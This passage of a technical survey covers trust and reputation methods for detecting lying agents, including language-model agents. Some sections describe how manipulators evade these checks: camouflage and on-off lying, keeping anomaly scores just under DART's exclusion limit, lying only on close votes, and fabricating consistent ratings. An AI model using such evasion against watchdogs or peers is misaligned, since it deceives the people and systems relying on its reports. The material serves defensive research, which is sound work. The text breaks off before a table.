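The agent with the short record could easily be an ordinary 80% agent after a lucky run. The last column shows a measure of confidence from *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), a trust model for software agents that do business with strangers. For a single vote, the decision maker needs only the expected reliability, because that is the chance that the agent's next report is right. Confidence matters for other choices, such as whether to test the agent further or exclude it permanently.

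### Known answers and later outcomes

The simplest way to build a record is to mix in questions whose answers the decision maker already knows. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* uses ten warm-up questions for this purpose, which is not many. If the pass mark is six out of ten, an honest agent from the running example passes 96.7% of the time, and a manipulator that flips half its reports still passes 37.7% of the time. With thirty questions and a pass mark of twenty, the honest agent passes 97.4% of the time and the manipulator 4.9%. The test questions also have to look like real ones, since a manipulator that recognises them will answer them correctly.

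An agent can sometimes check a source's past reports against what later happened. In TRAVOS, an agent assessing a supplier asks advisers how many good and bad dealings they have had with that supplier. If every adviser were honest, the agent could add their counts to its own, but a dishonest adviser could outweigh everyone else by claiming thousands of dealings. The agent therefore checks what happened when the same adviser gave similar advice in the past.

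Suppose an adviser reports that 15 of its 20 dealings with an agent went well, which gives an expected reliability of 0.73. TRAVOS groups advice into ranges, and this report falls between 0.6 and 0.8. Of the 20 past dealings that followed the adviser's advice in that range, 15 went well. Under the beta model, there is a 67% chance that the true success rate after such advice lies in the same range. TRAVOS therefore starts from a uniform prior and moves its mean and standard deviation 67% of the way towards those of the adviser's opinion. The 20 claimed dealings end up counting as about six. If the adviser had claimed 1,000 dealings in the same proportion, they would count as about 18, so exaggerating the number has little effect. If later outcomes had regularly contradicted the adviser, TRAVOS would give its report almost no weight, but would not treat it as evidence for the opposite.

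Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS with 101 simulated suppliers and 20 advisers, comparing it with an extended version of the beta reputation system that ignores opinions far from the average, an approach the next section covers. When half or all of the advisers lied, TRAVOS's error was never larger than the other method's, and it fell as experience with the advisers grew. When all of them lied, both methods did worse than assuming a reliability of 0.5 for every supplier, TRAVOS by less. With half the advisers lying and only ten past dealings with each adviser, using advice sometimes left the agent worse off than relying on its own experience alone, but this problem disappeared at twenty dealings.

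### Estimating reliability without answers

Often nobody ever learns the answers. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for this case, and *truth discovery*, the study of how to reconcile conflicting databases and websites, relies on the same idea. The method estimates the answers and the reliabilities together:

1. Take the majority's answer to each question as a first guess.
2. Score each agent by how often it agreed with those answers.
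3. Work out the answers again, this time weighting each agent by its score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Let the seven agents from the running example answer many questions, with two, three or four of them lying every time. One pass of the loop then gives these results:

| Liars among the seven | Majority right | Honest agents' score | Liars' score | Right after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
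| 2 | 73.7% | 77.3% | 26.3% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 41.0% | 61.0% | 59.0% | 41.0% |
| 4 | 0% | 20% | 100% | 0% |

With two liars, the loop works well. The liars' scores fall below one half, their weights turn negative, and the decision maker reverses their reports without being told the correct answer. With four liars, the majority is always wrong, so the liars get perfect scores. The honest agents' weights turn negative instead, and their correct reports count as evidence for the false answer.

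Three liars can control the loop's result even though they are a minority. The majority is right only when all four honest agents are, and the resulting scores are so close together that reweighting changes no decision. Dawid and Skene's own version is more flexible because it keeps a probability for each answer instead of a firm verdict. If it starts from the majority's verdicts, later passes recover the correct answers. But if it starts from vote shares, so that four votes to three means a probability of 57%, it ends up estimating the liars' accuracy at 100% and the honest agents' at 20%.

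The starting point matters so much because two explanations fit every set of reports equally well. For example, either the honest agents are right 80% of the time and the liars never are, or the liars are always right and the honest agents are right 20% of the time. To choose between them, the method has to assume that most agents are better than chance, which is false when most of them are manipulators.

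Attackers can also lie only some of the time. *Attack under Disguise* notes that the Dawid-Skene model tolerates some false data, but presents an attack on crowdsourcing designed to do as much damage as possible while hiding the attackers' behaviour. Manipulators could do this by voting with the majority on lopsided questions, where their votes can't change the answer, and lying together on close ones. The loop would then score them as accurate.

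### Physical evidence

Evidence that the agents don't control can break this symmetry. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) uses the geometry of what each agent can see. In its Multi-Agent Trust Estimator, cars and roadside units at a junction send a central computer their positions, the objects they have detected and an estimate of their field of view. An attacker controls some of these agents and can invent objects, remove real ones or move them in the agents' reports. The attacker holds valid cryptographic keys, so checking the sender's identity doesn't help.

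The central computer works out what each agent should have seen from how far its laser scanner's beams travelled before they hit something, which shows which areas were hidden from it. An agent loses trust if it fails to report a car in plain view, or reports one where agents with a clear view see an empty road, but not if it misses a pedestrian behind a parked truck. Each comparison produces a trust value between zero and one and a confidence in that value, and the computer uses both to update a probability distribution for the agent's trust. It also keeps a trust distribution for each tracked object. The computer then gives distrusted agents less influence, and flags or removes distrusted objects.

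In a driving simulator, this removed 94% of the tracking error that the attacks added, and the system identified compromised agents with nearly 90% accuracy. Unlike many earlier detectors for vehicle networks, it doesn't need an agent that is trusted from the start.

However, this evidence is not fully independent of the group. Hallyburton and Pajic define an agent's trust as consistency with physical laws and with trusted agents, so compromised agents with overlapping views could confirm each other's reports of a car that doesn't exist. The agents also report their own fields of view, so an attacker that could falsify those too could make any object it left out appear to be outside its view. Robot teams can get a signal that is harder to fake from the physical properties of their wireless transmissions, which the section on thresholds discusses.

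### Agents that turn after earning trust

ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out that the beta model treats an agent's behaviour as a fixed probability. Teacy and colleagues make the same assumption and call it unsafe. A manipulator can exploit this assumption with a *camouflage attack*, reporting honestly until the decision maker trusts it and then lying. In an *on-off attack*, it alternates between lying and reporting honestly to repair its record.

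The usual defence is a *forgetting factor* λ between zero and one. Before adding each new outcome, the decision maker multiplies the old counts r and s by λ, so that old evidence fades. In the long run the counts add up to at most 1/(1 − λ), which is ten outcomes when λ is 0.9. Suppose an agent gives 90 correct reports and then lies every time:

| Forgetting factor | Lies before its expected reliability falls below one half | Typical random variation in an honest agent's rating |
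|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | 91 | 0.04 after 90 reports, then shrinking |
| 0.98 | 31 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.08 |

Forgetting exposes an agent that starts lying much sooner, but it also makes honest agents' ratings less stable. At a factor of 0.9, the rating of an honest agent that is right 80% of the time keeps fluctuating however long it serves, and falls below 0.6 about 4% of the time by chance alone. Forgetting also helps the on-off attacker, because an agent with only lies in its remembered record needs just seven honest reports to bring its rating back above one half.

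The decision maker could deal with that problem by making trust faster to lose than to gain, for example by counting each wrong report as five. An on-off attacker would then need many honest reports to make up for one lie. But an honest agent that is right 80% of the time would end up with a rating of 0.44, as if it were worse than a coin toss. Such a rating no longer estimates reliability, so it can't go into the log-odds formula. It can still serve as an alarm if honest agents rarely make mistakes.

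Neither defence can catch a manipulator that lies no more often than honest agents err and saves its lies for the important questions.

### How harmful is camouflage?

In *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?*, Wang, Muller and colleagues (2016) found that camouflage is far from the most harmful attack over time, although researchers have often tested trust systems as if it were. They measured how much information a rating gives about what the adviser observed. An honest yes-or-no rating gives one bit, and the most harmful attack leaves the user with the fewest bits. The measure assumes that the user knows the share of honest advisers and the attackers' strategy, but not which advisers are attackers.

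Suppose half the advisers are attackers and each adviser gives two ratings. The user is *aware*, meaning it learns afterwards whether each rating was true.

- **Camouflage.** The attackers tell the truth and then lie. The first rating is worth a full bit. The second is as likely to be false as true, so it is worth nothing.
- **Always lying.** The first rating is worth nothing, but it exposes the attackers. The user can then reverse their second ratings, which are worth a full bit.
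- **The worst attack.** The attackers tell the truth the first time with probability one-third. Those that did so lie the second time, and the others toss a coin. Both ratings together are worth only 0.21 bits.

It makes no difference to an aware user when a camouflaged attacker starts lying, or whether it ever told the truth. Attackers do more damage by being unpredictable than by building a good reputation, and in the most harmful attacks they are more likely to lie than to tell the truth, even at the start.

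The results also show how much feedback helps. A *blind* user never finds out which ratings were true, so an adviser's past ratings are no evidence of its honesty. If at least half of a blind user's advisers are attackers, they can make every rating worthless indefinitely. If the user has any reliable hindsight, attackers can make n ratings worthless only when at most 1 in 2ⁿ advisers is honest, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten ratings.

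But Wang and colleagues add up the information from all the ratings, weighting each equally. If only the last rating matters, the ranking changes. In the example above, the last rating carries a full bit of information under constant lying but none under camouflage, so no attack can damage that rating more than camouflage does. A decision maker with a few critical decisions among many routine ones should therefore still worry about camouflage, especially if it accepts ratings as true and has no model of how attackers behave.

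### Reputation among language-model agents

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to groups of language models. In its system, RAPS, every agent keeps its own ratings of the others. When an agent passes on a task and gets a result back, a language model acting as its "watchdog" marks the result as acceptable or as misbehaviour. These marks update a beta rating with a forgetting factor of 0.9. The rating measures misbehaviour, so lower is better. An agent stops sending work to any peer whose rating reaches 0.7. Agents can also ask each other for their ratings, which they check against their own and give less weight than first-hand evidence.

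Li and colleagues tested the system on 153 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, with some agents instructed to lie:

| Truthful and lying agents | RAPS | RAPS without reputation | Ordinary debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 88.2% | 86.9% | 85.0% |
| 4 and 1 | 87.6% | 83.7% | 78.4% |
| 3 and 2 | 84.3% | 69.3% | 62.1% |
| 2 and 3 | 83.0% | 33.3% | 30.7% |
| 5 and 5 | 86.3% | 53.6% | 47.7% |

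With no liars, reputation changed the number of correct answers by only two. With three liars among the five agents, it raised accuracy from 33.3% to 83.0%. The lying majority didn't control the ratings, because the watchdog judges the content of a message without counting votes. However, one model working alone got 81.7% of the same questions right. The watchdog runs on the same model as the agents, so it could probably have answered most of them itself. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about questions too hard for the watchdog.

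The liars also lied from the start. By first-hand evidence alone, a newcomer reaches the limit of 0.7 after two bad messages, while an agent with a long, spotless record reaches it only after twelve. A manipulator that built up such a record first could therefore tell each peer ten more lies than a newcomer could. Honest newcomers can also be cut off. If the watchdog flags one honest message in five, an honest newcomer has a 4% chance of being cut off by a given peer after its first two messages. It then gets no more work from that peer, so it can't improve its rating there.

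*DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested agents that change their behaviour. A central program assigns the tasks, checks the results and records the agents' reputations on a blockchain. After each task, it calculates an anomaly score from failure, poor quality, failed verification, poor fit between agent and task, and lateness. If an agent's average score over its last five tasks reaches 0.65, the system excludes it permanently. Agents also lose reputation faster than they gain it, because recent anomalies and past failures both count against them.

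The simulation ran for 150 rounds with 19 honest agents and three attackers, which began corrupting their work in round 30:

| Share of its results that the attacker corrupted | Excluded in round | Rounds after the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32 | 2 |
| 70% | 41 | 11 |
| 60% | 50 | 20 |

The system excluded no honest agents. The share of successful tasks fell from 100% to 87.6% during the attack, then recovered to 99.8%. The reputation of the attacker that corrupted everything dropped from 0.50 to 0.057 in two rounds, while honest agents' reputations rose from 0.50 to between roughly 0.75 and 0.80 over the simulation. But every agent started at 0.50, so that attacker had built up no trust to abuse during the quiet first 29 rounds, which made them a weak test of camouflage.

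Exclusion probably did more than reputation to stop the attackers. The program chooses agents at random, with a preference for well-matched, reputable and less busy ones. If those three factors have equal weight, an agent whose reputation falls from one to zero still gets about 72% as many tasks as before.

An attacker that knows the exclusion rule can also avoid being excluded. Suppose every corrupted result scores the maximum of one and every honest result scores zero. An attacker that repeats a fixed pattern of three corrupted results in every five tasks keeps its average at 0.6 and never reaches the limit. Kumal and colleagues say they did not test such attackers. A stricter limit risks excluding honest agents. In a separate set of simulations, a limit of 0.35 caught attackers after 7.3 rounds on average but led to a false exclusion rate of 13.2%. Limits of 0.55 and above produced no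 false exclusions, with delays of up to 15.7 rounds. Averaging over 20 tasks instead of three raised the delay from 6.1 rounds to 48.

### When the group's decision serves as the truth

DART can check many results independently, for example by running tests on a program. If a decision maker without such checks treats the group's own decision as the right answer and raises its trust in every agent that agreed with it, an agent can improve its record by influencing the decision.

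In the previous section's example, three agents are rated 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, and the weighted vote always follows the top agent. If that agent starts lying every time, it still agrees with every decision, so its rating keeps rising. The two honest agents are each right 70% of the time, so they now agree with the decision only 30% of the time. As their ratings drift towards 0.3, their weights turn negative and the decision maker starts reversing their reports. Forgetting speeds this up because it erases the evidence from when the decisions were right.

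Scoring each agent against the decision the others would have reached without it helps against a lone manipulator. In this example, when the two honest agents agree, the liar contradicts them 84% of the time. But several manipulators can still confirm one another. RAPS has a milder form of the same problem in its second-hand ratings. A witness loses credit when its rating of a peer is far from what the listener already believes, so the first honest agent to notice that a peer has started misbehaving may lose credit for its warning.

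A decision maker whose only feedback is its own verdict is in the same position as Wang and colleagues' blind user. It needs answers from outside the group to some questions, but not all. It could thoroughly investigate a random 5% of its decisions and update trust only on those, so a manipulator could not tell in advance which lies would count against it. However, trust would adjust slowly. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, it takes seven investigated lies to bring a fully trusted agent's trust below one half, or about 140 decisions at that rate of checking.

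## Judging an agent by its disagreement with the others

A decision maker that has no known correct answers or outside evidence can still compare the reports with one another. The most common filter discards or down-weights reports from any agent that deviates from the rest. It needs no track record, so it can react to a new agent or one that has just started lying. Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska added a filter of this kind to the beta reputation system in 2004.

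On a single yes-or-no question with equal votes, the filter can't change the majority's answer. If four agents report a fault and three don't, discarding the three leaves the same verdict, but it makes the decision maker more confident. With seven honest agents who are each right 80% of the time, a four-to-three majority has an 80% chance of being right, the same as a single vote. A decision maker who saw only the four matching votes would put that chance at 99.6%. The filter affects decisions when reports are graded rather than yes-or-no, when weights differ, or when disagreeing lowers an agent's weight in later decisions.

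One disagreement is weak evidence against an agent. If two of the seven always lie, each liar disagrees with the majority on 73.7% of questions and each honest agent on 22.7%. But honest agents outnumber liars five to two, so they make up 43% of the dissenters. Most methods therefore lower trust in a dissenter gradually.

### Degree of conflict and trust revision

Jøsang and colleagues proposed a way of doing this for two sources with subjective opinions. They first discount each opinion by the existing trust in its source, and then measure the *degree of conflict*. For a yes-or-no question it is

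DC = |P_A − P_B| × (1 − u_A) × (1 − u_B),

where P is the probability that an opinion implies and u is its uncertainty. Two opinions conflict strongly only if they point in different directions and both claim a lot of evidence. Agent A's earlier opinion of (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and suspect B's opinion of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) give 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.47. If the decision maker has already discounted B to a trust of 0.2, the conflict is only 0.05, because B's opinion hardly counts any more.

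*Trust revision* then reduces the decision maker's trust in the conflicting sources. Source A loses a fraction DC × u_A / (u_A + u_B) of its trust, and B loses DC × u_B / (u_A + u_B). The belief and uncertainty removed from the decision maker's opinion of each source become disbelief. The source with the more uncertain opinion loses more trust, which a manipulator can exploit by exaggerating its evidence. If the decision maker trusted A and B completely beforehand, A loses 31% of its trust and B only 16%. Repeating the cumulative fusion with the revised trust leaves the probability of a fault at 36% and only raises the uncertainty from 0.07 to 0.19.

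Jøsang and colleagues simulated pairs of advisers to test whether trust revision penalised the right one. They measured the correlation between the error in an adviser's opinion and the trust it lost. Across random pairs, the correlation was 0.33. When an adviser who was right 10% of the time was paired with one who was right 90% of the time, the correlation was 0.77 for the worse adviser and −0.05 for the better one, so the better adviser tended to lose slightly less trust when its error was larger.

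With more than two sources, the decision maker needs a reference opinion to compare each one with. Jøsang, Zhang and Wang (2017), in *Multi-source trust revision*, take the average of all the opinions, according to Johannes Müller and colleagues. Let AC be the average conflict with the reference and MC the maximum. Each agent's *revision weight* is

RW = MC × (DC − AC) / (MC − AC).

An agent whose conflict with the others is average loses no trust, and the agent that disagrees most loses a fraction MC of its trust. A later paper, *Conflict Handling in Time-Dependent Subjective Networks*, also uses majority tendencies to revise trust in several sources at once.

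### A traffic system that excludes deviant agents

Averaging all the opinions lets manipulators drag the reference towards themselves. Müller and colleagues avoid this by looking for the largest group that agrees. In their system a central broker passes reports between vehicles and roadside units. A vehicle that receives conflicting reports refers them to the broker, which works through six steps:

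1. Discount each opinion by the trust in its source and by the distance and age of the information.
2. Link every two agents whose degree of conflict is below a threshold. Agents that are connected through such links form a cluster, and the largest cluster wins.
3. Average the opinions in that cluster to get the reference. If one agent has links to all the others in the cluster, use its opinion instead.
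4. Measure each agent's conflict with the reference.
5. Classify agents above the threshold as misbehaving. If clusters tied in step 2, choose the reference that makes the most agents honest.
6. Lower the trust in the misbehaving agents by their revision weights. In severe cases, revoke their certificates.

Suppose four of the seven agents report (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) on the fault, the other three report (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), and the broker's trust in each is 0.9. After discounting, the two groups' reports imply probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23, each with an uncertainty of 0.28. The conflict between the groups is 0.54 × 0.72² = 0.28, so a threshold of 0.2 puts them in separate clusters. The average conflict is 0.12 and the maximum is 0.28, so each of the three dissenters has a revision weight of 0.28, and the broker's trust in it falls from 0.9 to 0.65. If two of the dissenters are liars and the third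 is an honest agent that misread the machine, all three lose the same amount of trust. If two honest agents misread the machine, they and the two liars form the larger cluster, and the broker lowers its trust in the three agents that were right.

(The formula for the last step in Müller and colleagues' paper shrinks belief, disbelief and uncertainty alike, so they no longer add up to one. The two-source version, which moves the loss into disbelief, is presumably what they meant.)

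Clustering lets many agents with modest reputations overrule one with an excellent reputation, which helps against an agent that turns malicious after earning trust. However, very uncertain opinions can defeat it. If an eighth agent with a trust of 0.2 also reports (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), its discounted opinion is so uncertain that its conflict with every other agent is below 0.04. This links the two camps into one cluster and, if one reads step 3 literally, makes the eighth agent's opinion the reference. No agent conflicts with that reference, so the broker flags none of them. Leaving very uncertain opinions out of the clustering would prevent this.

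Müller and colleagues tested the method on the merging car from the start of this report. A roadside unit and vehicles A, B and C all estimate B's position. The roadside unit, A and B have 50 measurements each, and C, which is only now approaching, has ten. A and B collude to discredit the roadside unit by shifting their estimates by 0.75 metres, the standard deviation of the measurement noise. With thresholds between 0.15 and 0.2, the broker detected the collusion about 70% of the time and caught at least one of the two vehicles about 80% of the time. The attack succeeded in 5.7% to 11.7% of cases. The broker flagged too many honest agents at lower thresholds and missed real deviations at higher ones.

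Two of the four agents were colluding, so there was no honest majority and counting could not settle this case. The broker resolved it by also comparing the agents' reports of vehicle C's position. A and B did not know that C was there and had not prepared for the comparison.

A broker can gain this advantage deliberately by using *hidden observers*, the trusted agents that stay silent unless something is wrong. Colluders can match their reports only to those of agents they can see. Hidden observers are expensive, but a few may be enough to deter a manipulator that has to lie repeatedly. If one is watching on a random tenth of occasions and always recognises a lie, a manipulator that lies 20 times has an 88% chance of being exposed.

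The method can also repair a faulty agent. When the roadside unit was in error, it recalibrated itself against the reference. Over 1,000 runs, its estimates of the noise averaged 0.250 metres for the mean and 0.765 for the standard deviation, compared with true values of 0.25 and 0.75.

For a larger test, Müller and colleagues simulated the traffic of Cologne with 10% of the agents misbehaving. With a threshold of 0.1 and honest agents whose data were wrong 10% of the time, the method flagged about 45% of the misbehaving agents' reports and 10% of the honest agents' reports. They then estimated what would happen if the broker excluded an agent whenever it flagged all three reports in a batch of three. After 15 batches, or 45 reports, the shares excluded are

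- misbehaving agents: 1 − (1 − 0.45³)¹⁵ = 76.1%;
- honest agents: 1 − (1 − 0.10³)¹⁵ = 1.49%.

Equation 22 in the paper has a misprint that puts the false-positive rate in both formulas, but the published results match the corrected version above. Among 1,000 agents, the broker would exclude about 76 of the 100 misbehaving ones and about 13 of the 900 honest ones.

The share of honest agents excluded looks small partly because the calculation stops at 45 reports. After 3,000 reports, the same rule would have excluded 63% of them. The estimate also treats an agent's errors as independent from one report to the next, but a dirty lens or an unusual viewpoint causes several errors in a row. If an honest agent's report has a 50% chance of being flagged whenever its previous report in the batch was flagged, the share excluded after 45 reports rises from 1.49% to about 32%. A rule that waits for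 several disagreements in a row therefore protects honest agents from exclusion over chance errors, but not over errors caused by a lasting difference in what they can see.

### The confirmation-bias objection

The main objection to this kind of filtering is that it is confirmation bias, whatever the threshold. Tim Muller, Liu and Zhang (2015) make this argument in *The Fallacy of Endogenous Discounting of Trust Recommendations*. (Tim Muller also co-wrote the two-source revision method, and is not the Johannes Müller of the traffic system.) "Endogenous" discounting lowers a report's weight because of its content, whereas "exogenous" discounting uses separate evidence about the source. Muller and his colleagues accept that other evidence can outweigh a dissenting report, but they object to discarding the report, because that leaves the decision maker overconfident and makes a wrong belief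 hard to correct.

The model has a target, such as a hotel, whose hidden quality lies in one of ten equal intervals between 0 and 1. Each adviser names the right interval with probability one half, and otherwise names one of the nine wrong ones at random. Each recommendation therefore multiplies the odds of the named interval against any other by nine. The filter rejects a recommendation if the evidence so far gives its interval a probability of 5% or less.

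Suppose two advisers have named the lowest interval, so its probability is now 90% and each of the other intervals has 1.1%. A third adviser then names the interval from 0.7 to 0.8, and a fourth agrees. Without a filter, the third recommendation lowers the probability of the lowest interval to 83%, and the fourth leaves the two intervals tied at 48% each. With the filter, the user rejects both recommendations and keeps the lowest interval at 90%.

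The filter's result also depends on the order in which recommendations arrive. In one example, a user receives recommendations of 0.04, 0.07 and 0.72 in that order and rejects the last. If the user has already had an experience of quality 0.76 and a recommendation of 0.43, the filter rejects the 0.04 and the 0.07 and accepts the 0.72. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in any order. Muller and colleagues prove that when advisers don't collude, a user can evaluate each recommendation separately and multiply the results, so the user doesn't need to compare recommendations.

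The filter does the most damage when the first two advisers are both wrong and name the same interval, which has a probability of ½ × ½ × 1/9, or 1 in 36. From then on it rejects every recommendation of the true interval and accepts any that repeat the mistake, so the error grows exponentially with the number of recommendations. If the first two advisers are wrong but name different intervals, the true interval has a probability of 3.8%, which is also below the cut. The model therefore implies that a user with no experience of its own will reject the true interval whenever the first two advisers are both wrong, which happens a quarter of the time.

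Muller and colleagues also measured how the filter affects decisions and earnings. Over 10,000 simulated rounds, three users decided whether to deal with a target. One used all the recommendations, one filtered them, and one ignored them. With ten recommendations, the first two users disagreed on fewer than 10% of decisions, although the filter rejected correct recommendations in 15% to 20% of cases. The loss from a single bad decision is limited, however large the error in the belief behind it. The user without a filter earned the most. The user with the filter earned slightly less, but significantly more than the user who ignored all advice.

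They accept that a deviant recommendation is probably a lie. Their point is that correct weighting already allows for it. Let p₀ be the user's current belief, p_r the belief that the recommendation would justify if it were true, and q the chance that it is true. The new belief is proportional to

p₀ × (q × p_r + (1 − q) × uniform).

If p₀ and p_r hardly overlap, the first product is close to zero and the result stays near p₀. The dissenting report therefore loses most of its influence even without a filter, though a second dissenter can restore that influence.

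### Does collusion rescue the filter?

Defenders of the filter can reply that the proof covers only systems without collusion, and collusion is the main reason for wanting a filter. Muller and colleagues agree that the proof fails when advisers collude, because it requires the advisers' strategies to be independent. They add that their remaining argument "does not constitute a proof". One result holds with or without collusion, namely that a user who discards advice for contradicting the user's own experience commits the same fallacy.

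They argue that colluders can exploit comparisons between advisers by agreeing on a story. If a report gets more weight when more advisers make it, a larger coalition gains more. (The section on copies covers limits on a coalition's weight.) A target can also treat one group of honest agents differently from everyone else, so that that group's truthful reports look like collusion. A sound method therefore has to model how a coalition would behave.

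Suppose the decision maker knows that exactly two of the seven agents always lie, but not which two. The next table compares the true chance that the majority is right with the confidence of a decision maker that discards the dissenters and treats the remaining agents as independent and 80% accurate.

| Split | How often it occurs | Majority is right | Confidence after discarding dissenters |
|---|---|---|---|
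| 4 to 3 | 61.4% | 66.7% | 99.6% |
| 5 to 2 | 37.9% | 86.5% | 99.9% |
| 6 to 1 | 0.6% | 0% | 99.98% |
| 7 to 0 | 0.03% | 0% | 99.99% |

In a five-to-two split, there is an 86.5% chance that the two dissenters are the two liars, so disagreement is good evidence of which agents are lying. But the correct answer can never get more than five votes, so if six agents agree, their answer is wrong and the filter would discard the only correct report.

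The reply is therefore only partly right. Collusion makes it reasonable to use disagreement to identify possible liars and to apply that knowledge to later questions, but it doesn't justify removing dissenters from the question on which they dissented. Jøsang and colleagues' method does a mild version of this when it revises trust and then fuses the same opinions again, because it counts the disagreement twice. Muller and colleagues don't rule out such filters where no better method is available, but they ask designers to compare a filter with the best alternative and not just with using no filter, which is too easy a test.

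### Comparing an agent with itself

A dissenter's report can also be tested for internal consistency, which doesn't penalise an unpopular view as such. *Towards secure judgments aggregation in AHP* (Kułakowski, Szybowski and colleagues, 2023) applies this test to the analytic hierarchy process, a method in which experts compare options two at a time. An expert who rates A twice as good as B, and B three times as good as C, should rate A six times as good as C. The more an expert's ratings depart from this rule, the less weight the expert receives. The paper compares this test with one that down-weights experts whose ratings are far from the group's average, and with a mixture of the two.

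In each of 4,000 simulated decisions, 20 experts ranked five to seven options. A briber wanted the runner-up to win and corrupted the leader's strongest supporters one at a time until it did, which usually took one to three experts. For groups whose average inconsistency was at most 0.1 on a standard index, the methods performed as follows:

| Weighting method | Original winner restored | Ranking changed although all experts were honest |
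|---|---|---|
| Distance from the group | 89% | 8% |
| Internal consistency | 85% | 5.6% |
| Mixture | 88% | 4.9% |

The mixture prevented almost as many manipulations as the distance test and did less damage when there was no manipulation, so it is the best of the three unless manipulation is very common.

The simulated bribes were unusually easy to detect, though. A corrupted expert rated the runner-up nine times as good as every other option, and every other option nine times as good as the leader. To be consistent, the expert would have had to rate the runner-up 81 times as good as the leader, but the reported ratio was nine. Kułakowski and colleagues concede that an expert can be perfectly consistent and completely dishonest, but they consider this unlikely when people answer many questions in random order under time pressure. A software agent can do it easily by inventing a score for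 each option and reporting the ratios. The test is therefore better suited to checking human experts and careless programs than to catching a capable manipulator.

### Signs that the filter is removing honest dissenters

The most direct check is to measure how often dissenting reports are right. If the decision maker later learns the answers to a random sample of questions, it can compare the share of dissenting reports that were right with the share expected from honest error. A high share means that the filter is penalizing correct reports and favoring the majority's wrong ones. When all seven agents are honest, only 7% of dissenting reports are right. When two always lie, the share rises to 28%, mainly because of questions on which three of the five honest agents are right and the two liars join the two mistaken agents to outvote them. Among the honest agents in the group with two liars,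 64% of dissenting reports are right.

Among language models, correct dissent is common. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) had three models from different companies debate 1,754 benchmark questions. The models split two to one on 686 of them, and the minority was right in 25.5% of those splits. That share ranged from 14% on one benchmark to 47% on another, so a filter that discards the dissenting answer can do little harm on one kind of question and a lot on another. Still, always siding with the minority would have lowered overall accuracy by 19 percentage points compared with siding with the majority.

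He and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise splits in which the minority was right. The most useful signals measured how much support each side's reasoning had received during the debate. The number of agents that had joined the majority without giving a substantive reason also helped. The classifier overturned 48 majority verdicts, 39 of them correctly, and raised accuracy by 1.7 points. Part of that gain came from using the correct answers to choose a separate threshold for each benchmark, and a single threshold raised accuracy by 1.1 points. When GPT-4o read the debates and picked the winner instead, it overturned more correct verdicts than wrong ones.

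What the discarded agents have in common is also worth checking, because if most of them share a style, a sensor type or a viewpoint, the filter may be detecting that difference and not dishonesty. *BlindGuard* (2025), a defence that looks for outliers among language-model agents, gives an example in its error analysis. On a probability puzzle about homework, honest agents that simply calculated the answer looked like outliers because the rest of the group reasoned in a different style. Some malicious agents escaped detection by staying on topic and adding plausible caveats.

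Two further tests don't require knowing the correct answers. The decision maker can run the filter on the same reports in a different order. If it then discards different agents, its choice depends on which reports came first. The decision maker can also run the filter on a group known to be honest, as Kułakowski and colleagues did, to see how much filtering changes the result when there are no manipulators.

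These checks are impossible if the system keeps only the final answer. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) used an automated auditor to examine 14,400 medical cases handled by groups of language models, and found that a wrong consensus had suppressed a correct minority view in 5.11% of them. This was detectable because the auditor followed the agents' discussion. A clinician who saw only the agreed diagnosis would not have known that any agent had disagreed. A decision maker that discards a report should therefore store it with the reason for discarding it.

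## Checking the content of a report

An agent with an excellent record can still send a bad report. It may be honest but not know enough to answer the question, or it may have relied on a forged document. It may also have reported accurately until now so that it could manipulate this decision. Track records and comparisons with the group are evidence about the agent. When a report is a written answer with reasons, the decision maker can also examine the answer itself.

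*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which ten language-model agents must find the centre of the circle x² − 6x + y² + 2y = 9. Seven honest agents answer (3, −1), and three manipulators with better records answer (3, 1). Suppose the records put each manipulator at 95% accuracy and each honest agent at 75%. The log-odds weights then add up to 8.83 for the wrong answer and 7.69 for the right one, so a weighted vote picks the wrong answer. Completing the square gives (x − 3)² + (y + 1)² = 19, which shows that the centre is (3, −1) regardless of the agents' records.

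Few reports are so easy to check. The decision maker can run a program on test cases or compare a quotation with its source, but most diagnoses have no such quick test. It then needs an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, which can come from the agent's own words, from the inside of the agent's model, or from somebody else:

| Signal | Where it comes from | How a manipulator can defeat it |
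|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The agent writes a number beside its answer | Write a higher number |
| Probed confidence | A classifier reads the model's internal activity | Run the model where the decision maker can't inspect it |
| Verifier's score | Another model or a reference source assesses the answer | Write an answer that the verifier accepts, or take over the verifier |

### Confidence, stated and probed

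*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CP-WBFT, a method for weighting agents in a group of language models by their confidence. It has two versions. In the prompt-level version, each agent solves the problem and then states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.

The hidden-level version uses the language model's internal representation of an answer instead of asking the model about it. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every word or word fragment as a list of several thousand numbers. The method takes these lists from one layer, averages them over the whole answer and compresses the result to 256 numbers. A simple classifier, trained on answers known to be right or wrong, then estimates whether the answer is right. On school maths problems, it classified about 85% of test answers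 correctly.

Each agent first adopts the answer of a neighbour that is more confident than itself. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties. Unlike adding log-odds weights, this rule lets one agent with a confidence of 0.95 beat six agents with 0.90, even though six independent agents that are each right 90% of the time would be far stronger evidence.

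The rule suits a group with one good agent and many poor ones, and that is how Zheng and colleagues tested it. Six of the seven agents were "Byzantine", but nobody had told them to lie. They were simply weaker models: GPT-3.5-turbo beside one GPT-4o mini for stated confidence, and Llama 3 beside one Llama 3.1 for probed confidence. Each task had ten questions, chosen because strong models did well on them and weak ones badly. When every agent could communicate with every other, the results were:

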